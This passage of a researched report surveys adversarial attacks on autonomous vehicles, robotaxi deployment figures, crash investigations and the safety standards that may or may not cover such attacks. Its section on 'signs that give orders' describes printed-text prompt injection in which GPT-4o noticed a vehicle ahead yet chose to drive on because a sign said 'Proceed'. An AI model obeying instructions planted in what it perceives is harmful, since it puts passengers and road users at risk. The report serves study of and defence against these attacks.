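The test speed may also have affected the results. A car at 5 mph takes about nine seconds to cover 20 metres and records some 270 frames, compared with about 54 at 25 mph. For a system with memory, each extra frame is another chance to detect the sign, so hiding might work somewhat better at normal speed. But the extra frames are nearly identical, so the gain could be small.

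### Complete driving systems in a simulator

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on whole driving systems rather than on sign reading alone. The researchers used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. CARLA has a public competition for driving agents, which are programs that take in sensor data and output steering, throttle and braking. The researchers attacked three submitted agents without changing the agents' code.

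All three agents, called TCP, NEAT and Rails, see the road only through cameras. In Rails, a neural network outputs driving commands directly. In TCP and NEAT, the network predicts waypoints, a short series of positions for the car to pass through. A PID controller, a standard feedback method much older than deep learning, then turns the waypoints into steering and throttle. TCP and NEAT also have a rule based on GPS. If the waypoints point too far away from the next position on the planned route, the agent steers towards that position instead.

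The attacker in this study knew the weights of the image-processing network but nothing about the rest of the agent, and could place one fixed printed patch in the simulated town. Wong and colleagues designed some patches to stop the car and others to steer it off course.

The stopping attacks worked on all three agents. On a straight road, TCP drove normally past a patch of random noise and past an optimised patch that did not account for the simulator's lighting. It stopped only when the patch accounted for lighting and colour, and three repetitions gave the same result. The researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch because daylight bleached its colours, so a printed patch in real sunlight might do worse.

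The steering attacks failed at first. The patches were meant to push the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road, and to make it carry straight on at a right-hand bend. In TCP and NEAT, the patches changed the network's predicted waypoints, but the cars stayed in lane. Wong and colleagues then disabled parts of each agent to find out why.

When the researchers disabled TCP's GPS rule, it left its lane, so the rule had protected it. NEAT still made the turn without the rule, probably because its PID controller smoothed away the patch's fairly weak effect. The researchers then replaced the network's prediction with a constant command to turn left, as if an attacker had complete control of it. Both agents still stayed in lane with the GPS rules on, but left it with the rules off. NEAT's controller could therefore absorb a small error but not a large one, while the GPS rule protected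 against both. The researchers give no steering results for Rails, which has neither waypoints nor a GPS target.

The GPS rule worked because it used information that the patch could not alter. Developers had added such rules to correct navigation errors, not to stop attackers, and other researchers have found that they sometimes cause mistakes in ordinary driving. They also protect against only some outcomes. A route can show that a left turn is wrong but not that there is no reason to stop, and neither agent had anything else to contradict a false reason for braking. An unnecessary stop is a nuisance on a quiet street but could cause a collision on a motorway.

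Wong and colleagues studied agents first published in 2021 and 2022, at two locations in one simulated town. They calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations. Elsewhere, an attacker might be able to push the car off course without triggering the rule, especially an attacker who knows about it. The patches in this study were designed without knowledge of the rule.

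### A lead car that chooses the route

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attacked TCP, but to divert the car to a destination the attacker had chosen rather than to make it crash or leave its lane. A screen on the back of a simulated car about 12 metres ahead drew the victim away from its route, one junction at a time. A camera on the lead car recorded how the victim responded, and if the victim did not turn enough, the screen showed a different pattern.

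They tested this against TCP and SimLingo, a newer system built on a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together). Both are end-to-end designs that plan a path and use a PID controller to follow it. Against each system, the attacker succeeded on 34 of 39 routes, bringing the victim within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination. On routes with one junction, 12 of 13 attempts worked against SimLingo and all 13 against TCP. Routes with three junctions gave the victim more chances to return to its own route, and 10 of 13 attempts worked against each system.

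TCP kept to its lane in Wong's study but followed the attacker's route in Sun's. Several differences could explain this. The car passed Wong's fixed patch once, whereas Sun's screen stayed in front of the car and corrected the attack when it failed. Sun and colleagues also designed the patterns to keep working when the victim's GPS and navigation inputs varied. At a junction, several directions are physically possible, so a wrong choice looks much more like normal driving than a swerve into oncoming traffic does. The GPS rule is the obvious thing to examine next, since TCP resisted Wong's attack only while the rule was on.

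A test with a fixed patch can make a driving system look safer than it is against an attacker who watches and adjusts. The adjustments also kept the victim's driving inconspicuous enough that a passenger in an unfamiliar city might notice nothing wrong. In a comparison on the same routes, the hijacked car ran no red lights, though it rolled through two of five stop signs without making the required second stop.

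The attack has practical weaknesses. It needs a vehicle with a large rear screen to stay directly in front of the victim for the whole journey, but red lights and other traffic sometimes separated the two cars. Heavy rain blurred the pattern, and low sun reflected off the back of the lead car and changed its colours. These effects reduced the victim's compliance in three of the 14 combinations of weather and light tested on one route. An image filter intended to suppress adversarial patches cut the number of successful hijacks on single-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14, but four of the five cars that escaped had already covered 98 to 99% of the attacker's route.

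In the main tests, the attacker knew the victim's network or one very like it. Sun and colleagues found that patterns made for one version of TCP also worked on another, but both versions use the same type of image-processing network, so this is much easier than transfer between two manufacturers' cars. Outside simulation, they report successful hijacks of model cars on indoor tracks, using a phone as the screen.

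*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which alters the camera's images instead of the scene. It uses an image-generating model to make a version of each image that looks unchanged to a person but disturbs the driving network. The attack targets the transformer, a type of network component that many end-to-end systems now share, and the attacker needs detailed access to that component but not to the rest of the system. Zeng and colleagues report that the altered images substantially worsened driving in CARLA and also affected models other than the one they were designed for.

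If many companies build on similar transformers, attacks might transfer between their cars better than the sign patterns did between the four commercial models. This is a concern for future designs. The attack is less worrying as an immediate threat because, like any digital attack, it requires access to the car's data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that false data could arrive over a wireless link between vehicles and roadside equipment, but this would work only on a car that uses such data for driving.

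### Signs that give orders

Systems built on vision-language models can also read text, which creates a weakness that older detectors lacked. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put ordinary printed words where a vehicle's camera would see them, such as "Proceed" on a sign near a crossing. People can read the sign too, and the model reads it correctly but mistakenly treats it as an instruction, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

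One of their tests used DriveLM, a driving system in which a model answers a series of questions about the road ahead and then about what the car should do. The signs produced the answer the attacker wanted for 81.8% of images with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, and for 54.7% with InternVL, a smaller open model. The choice of words mattered most, but colour and layout mattered too. In one example, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but chose to go when the word appeared in different colours.

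The researchers scored the DriveLM test on the model's written answers to individual images, without simulating any driving. As a baseline, they also recorded how often each model gave the attacker's answer when there was no sign. The DriveLM and drone figures in the table come from images they had not used to design the signs.

| Test | Model | Attacker's answer, no sign | Attacker's answer, with sign |
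|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM driving decisions | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM driving decisions | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choice of drone landing site | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Choice of drone landing site | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
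| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the wrong driving answer for a third of the DriveLM images without the sign, and adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was much more reliable without the sign but followed it much more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on unfamiliar images to its better ability to read text, so greater capability does not necessarily make a model safer.

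For the robot car test, the team placed a second small vehicle in front of a small robot car, so the right command was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene with the robot's camera in varied lighting. GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one case it described the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then output the command to continue because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

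The test that came closest to a complete system used a simulated drone that had to choose between two roofs. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear one. When the roof strewn with debris had a sign saying it was safe to land, the drone went there in 92% of runs. The researchers repeated the same flight path each time, so the result shows only that the attack is reliable in that scene.

GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models that were not trained specifically to drive or fly. Burbano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the developer's standing instructions to the model. A carmaker could keep these instructions secret, train the model to ignore instructions in the scene, or use the model only to advise other software. The researchers doubt that ordinary training for driving would remove the weakness unless developers also trained against such attacks. They did not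 test any production vehicle.

### What nobody here has tried on a robotaxi

None of these experiments involved a robotaxi in commercial service. The sign study tested commercial cars that anyone can buy, and the complete driving agents were research software. A researcher can take an ordinary car to an empty road, but a robotaxi is harder to test because it belongs to its operator, and altering signs or projecting patterns on a public street would endanger passengers and other road users.

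Results from the other systems do not carry over easily to Waymo. Its additional sensors and path-checking layer may prevent a pattern that fools one camera network from changing how the car drives. But a robotaxi has no driver to notice a missed stop sign, and the driver was the main protection in Tesla's reply to Keen Lab. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, the kind of component that the printed signs misled, and no one outside the company knows how it would respond to such a sign.

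Operators may well have run their own tests, but outsiders cannot judge the risk unless operators publish the car's behavior as well as the network's outputs. The published results would need to include how many times the car approached an altered sign, at what speed, and how often it failed to stop.

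## Did adoption slow after 2013, and what did slow it?

The spread of robotaxis can show whether companies and regulators acted as though the discovery of adversarial examples mattered, and what led them to halt deployment in the cases where they did. It can't show how a car would behave under attack.

### The networks came after the warning

When Szegedy and colleagues published their finding, self-driving cars used little neural perception, so there was little to withdraw. In the Slashdot thread under mikejuk's May 2014 post, one of the highest-rated replies was titled "Google's algorithm is not a neural network". Another reader thought that using a neural network as a car's main decision-maker was "perhaps something best left to video games".

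These were outsiders' impressions, and they soon went out of date. In 2015 Google researchers, including members of the car project, described a pedestrian detector built from deep networks that ran at 15 frames a second (Angelova, Krizhevsky and colleagues, *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection with Deep Network Cascades*). The paper shows that the engineers were moving toward deep networks, though it does not prove that the detector was running in the cars. Three years later, in *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo trained a network on 30 million examples of human driving to choose the car's path, and tested it on a real vehicle. By 2025 Waymo was describing learned components at nearly every stage from sensors to trajectory.

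Google can't have missed the warning, since several of the people who discovered adversarial examples worked there. Alex Krizhevsky had built AlexNet, the network that labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". Fear of attacks could have kept neural networks out of cars more easily in 2014 than later, because declining to adopt them then would have meant giving up only the benefits they promised, whereas removing them from a finished system is expensive.

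However, neural networks were much more accurate than the alternatives. In the main image-recognition contest of 2012, AlexNet had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry, which used older methods. A developer who avoided neural networks because of adversarial examples would have accepted many more ordinary mistakes to guard against an attacker who might never appear.

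### From 50,000 rides a week to half a million

Waymo is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, and its ride count is the simplest measure of deployment.

| Date | Waymo rides per week | US markets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 50,000 | a few |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | not given |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000, on surface streets | 15 |

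The first figure comes from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, the second and fourth from Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and the third from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*. The company gave the latest number to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The count of 15 cities comes from Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

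Rides grew fivefold in the first 11 months and doubled in the next 11. Growth seems to have slowed further after March 2026, although "over 500,000" is a lower bound and the November figure leaves out freeways. Levin reports that Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

All these numbers come from Waymo. California offers a partial check, because operators there must report ride counts to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which can penalise them for errors. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in the filings for September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

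Other operators are growing too. Tesla started commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA. By 11 November the Texas state register listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo ones, according to *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) from Tesla Mag, a site for Tesla owners. The site notes that a registered vehicle is not necessarily in service and that the register does not count rides. In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, the level Waymo had reached that April.

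None of this shows that robotaxis are profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports. Lack of money could therefore also slow expansion, though investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February and lenders added $5 billion in October.

### The crash record

Waymo's latest safety analysis, published on 24 September 2026, covers 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It estimates reductions of 95% for crashes with serious injuries or worse and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

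The first two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes (841 divided by 0.82) and that Waymo's cars had about 185. Waymo's rate is then 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. Waymo also says that at least 841 people avoided injury, which assumes one injured person per crash.

The number of crashes is fairly easy to verify, since operators have to report them. The human benchmark is harder to establish, because it depends on which drivers and roads the analyst chooses and on how many minor crashes people never report. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), separate analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over an earlier 25.3 million miles and found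 92% fewer bodily injury claims, though it did the study jointly with Waymo.

Hubbard reports 201 collisions in the California filings for the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though the cars drove 18% further. The resulting rate of 6.0 per million miles is much higher than Waymo's injury figure because the state counts any contact, however slight.

Even 270 million miles is too few to compare death rates. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, and chance alone could easily double or halve that number.

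### What did stop the cars

Services have stopped and regulators have intervened several times since 2018. The last column of the table shows whether anyone deliberately deceived the car's sensors, according to the official or company account of each case.

| Date | Event | Consequence | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona | Uber stopped testing on public roads until December | None |
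| October 2023 | A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits; Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide | None |
| From October 2024 | Teslas crashed in glare, fog and dust | Federal investigation, now covering 3.2 million vehicles | None; natural conditions |
| From October 2025 | Drivers reported Teslas running red lights | Federal investigation of 2.88 million vehicles | None mentioned |
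| From October 2025 | Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | Recall of over 3,000 vehicles; second federal inquiry in November 2026 | None in the stated cause |
| January 2026 | A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica | Two federal investigations; service continued | None mentioned |
| May 2026 | Waymo cars entered freeway work zones | Freeway rides stopped for over two months; recall of 3,871 vehicles | None in the stated cause |
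| November 2026 | Waymo cars entered a freeway work zone again | California banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways; Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere | None in the stated cause |

Of these, the Uber crash most resembles what an adversarial attack might do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking at her phone. An attacker trying to hide a pedestrian would want a similar sequence of errors, but here a dark road and poor software design produced it without an attack.

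Cruise's robotaxi failed after a crash had already begun. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, but its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. The cover-up probably damaged the company as much as the software failure did. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

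#### School buses and work zones

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with its cars' driving decisions. US drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing, but Waymo had also designed its cars not to obstruct buses. According to recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car could stop correctly, then drive on because its software determined that it might be blocking the bus. Waymo said the sensors worked throughout. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts this as the company's fourth recall in two years.

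A case in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. The car stopped for a bus and sent a query to the assistant, in Michigan, about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which reports the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant's answer misled the car as a sticker or printed sign would in an attack, and no other check in the car overruled it.

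Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo had finished installing the software update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

The freeway cases are harder to classify. In the spring, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. They could have misread the signs, or read them correctly and chosen the wrong path. On 5 November three more cars entered a closure on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's ban took effect on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV called Waymo's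 freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited "recurring incursions", which doesn't identify the part of the software that failed. Popa writes that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

A human driver might also have hit the child in Santa Monica, who had stepped out between two queuing cars. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line.

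#### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating perception failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system, after a car using it killed a pedestrian. The system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras and alert the driver, but it gave no useful warning in nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A later software update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

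*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes how NHTSA's inquiry grew from four crash reports to cover every Tesla model on sale. NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Drivers have kept using the system during two years of investigation, so the inquiry has had far less effect than California's order to Waymo, which came six days after an incident that injured nobody. Part of the difference may be that regulators can't rely on a human driver in a robotaxi.

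The second investigation concerns traffic laws. NHTSA opened it with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Some owners complained that the system did not recognise traffic lights correctly. NHTSA has also opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026), but the petitioner's evidence is three video links.

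Other crashes remain unexplained. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers inside. The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators have not confirmed this, and that Tesla had already recalled about 2.03 million vehicles after an inquiry into collisions with parked emergency vehicles.

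### Cones, fires and the record of attacks

People have interfered with robotaxis on purpose, but with simpler methods than adversarial patterns. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Cruise or Waymo car made it stop until someone removed the cone. The car may have perceived the cone correctly. The activists were exploiting its caution, which required no knowledge of its software. In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire. According to Hubbard, an earlier analysis by Matthew Raifman showed that the protests depressed ridership until September.

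Both fit the argument by Gilmer and colleagues that an attacker will usually take the easiest route, since for now a cone costs less and works more reliably than an optimised pattern. They also show that some people do want to attack these cars.

It is much harder to say whether anyone has used an adversarial pattern on a public road. No official account of the cases above lists one as a cause, but those accounts cover only incidents that somebody noticed and investigated. A car's log entry is the same whether it misses an altered stop sign or a dirty one. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the camera images, a reason to suspect the sign, and preferably the sign itself, before anyone replaced it.

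Crash data may not be good enough to show whether attacks have caused crashes. According to Jalopnik, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data storage and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes in which Full Self-Driving was on, and the agency thinks Tesla may have under-reported them as a result. If a manufacturer can't reliably list the crashes, it is unlikely to have checked each one for signs of an attack.

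Industry paid little attention to the problem in its early years, according to surveys of practitioners. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations, from large companies to government bodies. People at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviewees worried most about data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. Some regarded attacks on models as a remote concern compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

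The study is six years old and was not about vehicles, and a bank or a retailer would naturally worry more about data poisoning than about a sticker on a road sign. But it suggests that the discovery had little visible effect on deployment partly because many companies had not yet built anything in response to it. The lack of a response is therefore poor evidence that engineers had studied the risk and judged it small.

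### What a delay would have looked like

Self-driving cars arrived later than their developers predicted. In September 2012, Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. Brin made his forecast, however, before Szegedy and colleagues published, so the missed deadline shows only that something was harder than he expected.

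Growth since then can't reveal a delay either. Write R(t) for the number of rides a week at time t if nobody had discovered adversarial examples, and suppose the discovery delayed everything by a period D. The observed number would then be

R(t − D),

which is the same curve moved to the right. It rises just as steeply. If the discovery had cost Waymo exactly a year, the company would otherwise have reached 500,000 rides in March 2025 instead of March 2026, and the table of rides above would look equally impressive. Fast growth rules out a permanent halt, but it is compatible with almost any value of D.

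A delay can still show up in a company's stated reasons or in a break in the adoption curve, as Waymo's 2026 freeway pause did. The company stopped freeway rides in May after a specific kind of incident, filed a recall describing the fault, and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that California rides averaged about 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. He cannot prove that the pause caused the dip, but the dates fit and the company's actions explain it.

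If adversarial attacks had delayed deployment, there should be evidence of it, such as a launch postponed after a demonstration on the company's own car, a recall to retrain a sign detector, or a permit withheld until the developer had tested against altered signs. The halts and recalls since 2018 have other explanations, and most followed an injury or a repeated traffic violation. In 2019, Tencent used stickers on the road to make a Tesla steer towards oncoming traffic, but no comparable delay or recall followed.

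This method would miss any delay that a company kept private, and any effects that didn't change a launch date, such as extra engineering time. So the record is good evidence that there was no long, public delay, but a short, private one could easily have gone unrecorded.

Attacks may not stay rare, since they could increase with the number of self-driving cars. Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so the 270 million miles in Waymo's safety analysis equal about 45 minutes of the country's driving. During the years the analysis covers, an altered sign on a randomly chosen American road would have stood for a long time before a robotaxi passed it. In parts of San Francisco, a robotaxi would now pass such a sign within a few minutes, and Waymo lists 15 more US cities as its next locations.

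## Do safety rules treat being fooled as a reason to refuse approval?

California barred Waymo from its freeways only after the company's cars had driven into work zones. Approval rules are meant to work earlier, by requiring developers to provide evidence that a product is safe before the public is exposed to it. A regulator concerned about adversarial examples could withhold approval until the developer showed that its network resists them.

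### A standard written for faults

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, dates from 2011. It covers functional safety, which means protection from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how severe the harm could be, and how well a driver could keep control. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing.

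In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) report on six workshops with Swedish automotive companies, including Volvo, about how a neural network fits into this scheme. They based the discussions on a camera that detects animals. The car may hit an animal the camera misses, or brake for one that isn't there and be hit from behind. They concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep networks.

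One problem is deciding what counts as a fault. A network that misses a moose may be working as designed, without a hardware failure or programming mistake. Because it learned from examples, nobody wrote a full description of a moose that it could violate.

The prescribed checks don't suit neural networks either. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to inspect the source code and measure how much of it their tests exercise. In an ordinary program, different inputs follow different branches, so an untested branch may hide a bug. A typical detection network does the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph exercises nearly all the code but shows almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one. Inspecting the code is no more useful, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which may number in the hundreds of millions.

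The workshop participants wondered whether they could treat misclassifications as hardware failures, for which the standard has numerical targets. At level D the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that errs on one frame in a thousand makes 108 errors an hour. Tracking makes most of these harmless, and engineers could in principle calculate how often random errors would combine into a dangerous failure. But that calculation doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker can make the errors fall in consecutive frames.

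In the summer of 2017 the researchers also surveyed 49 practitioners, including 20 who worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. When asked about seven challenges, 29 respondents rated robustness extremely important. In the workshops, robustness had mostly meant coping with dusk, rain and glare. Adversarial attacks were the only challenge that seemed less urgent than the rest, and only slightly. Only ten respondents thought their organisations were well prepared for machine learning in safety-critical products.

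The survey's sample was small and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so its ranking of attacks is weak evidence. The survey is better evidence that practitioners had trouble testing neural networks, with or without attacks. Borg and colleagues thought closing the gap would probably take new standards rather than revisions of the old one.

### A sticker between the standards

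Several new standards followed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera faces low sun. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the approaches of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI, with guidance on training data, analysing a model's errors and arguing that the model is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address but doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

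Deliberate interference comes under separate rules. UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020 and binding on new cars in the European Union, requires manufacturers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks. Authorities must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done the risk assessment or has not protected the vehicle against the risks it found. A weakness to attack can therefore already block a car's approval, provided that the attack counts as a cyber threat.

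The regulation may not cover a printed pattern on a stop sign, because it is about threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, and most of the threats it lists involve servers, wireless links, software updates or data ports. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any of these. ISO 21448 would cover a sign that a car misreads because of ordinary graffiti, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

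| Why the car misreads the stop sign | Rule that most naturally applies |
|---|---|
| A camera cable has failed | ISO 26262 |
| The sun is low, or the sign is dirty or has graffiti on it | ISO 21448 |
| Someone has broken into the car's computer and altered the image | UN Regulation 155 |
| Someone has put a pattern on the sign to fool cars | None clearly |

The same sticker could therefore fall under ISO 21448 if a child put it there for fun, and perhaps under no rule if a saboteur did. A careful manufacturer would analyse both cases, and an authority could interpret its powers broadly enough to require this. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao similarly argued that existing rules concentrate on the vehicle and its components and neglect threats from the surroundings, including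 adversarial attacks.

### Approval before sale or correction afterwards

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies for itself that a new model meets the federal safety standards, and can then sell it without federal approval. No federal official can therefore reject a car before sale because its cameras are easy to fool. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls after sale, but it would have to show that this weakness was a safety defect. States may require permits for driverless operation, as California does.

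European countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. Until recently, there was no international rule for approving a car that can drive everywhere without a driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted one on 24 June 2026. The regulation, numbered 185 in working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also covers buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. The treaty usually allows six months for objections, so the regulation would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest.

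The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries without type approval can use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to document a safety case for the whole driving task. They must also monitor the vehicles after deployment and report what they find.

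Under rules built on a safety case, an assessor can refuse approval because a system is vulnerable to attack, but does not have to. The assessor can ask what the car does when someone has altered a stop sign and reject a poor answer, but if the question is never asked, a manufacturer might win approval with a case that covers only ordinary driving. Much will depend on the first few assessments, because they will show later applicants what evidence is enough. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

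### The law that names adversarial examples

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must prevent attacks, detect them or limit their effects, and the article lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the attacks covered. It sets no maximum rate at which attacks may succeed.

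The EU AI Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Its first annex divides products that already have their own safety laws into two lists. Developers of high-risk AI for products in Section A must meet Article 15 directly. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to them. These include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and a new article on tests in real-world conditions. The others amend each sector's laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A carmaker will therefore have a duty equivalent to Article 15 only once the Commission has added one to vehicle law.

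In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act with a regulation called the AI Omnibus, which left Article 15 unchanged. According to one of its recitals, the laws for Section B products are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but it gives no date. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the change for aviation was narrower, extending the duty to take the requirements into account to seven articles of the civil aviation law.

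The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026 for some systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late and that governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European standard on AI cybersecurity, which should help explain what Article 15 means in practice, was still a draft in July 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18282* (2026).

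Medical devices remain in Section A, so most AI that reads scans will have to meet Article 15 from August 2028. The Commission may relax particular requirements if existing device law already gives equal protection. Models already on sale by that date are exempt until their designs change significantly. A hospital supplier that first sells a scan-reading system in July 2028 can keep selling new copies of the same model for years without meeting Article 15, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier that redesigned the network to resist attacks might lose the exemption if the redesign counted as a significant change, so the exemption could discourage the kind of improvement Article 15 is meant to bring about.

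### Aviation asks for evidence about learning

Aviation has a longer history with neural networks than the car industry. Of the 64 papers in Borg and colleagues' literature review, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, and most of those concerned networks that adjust an aircraft's flight controls. To certify conventional aircraft software, engineers must trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They can't do this with a network, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway".

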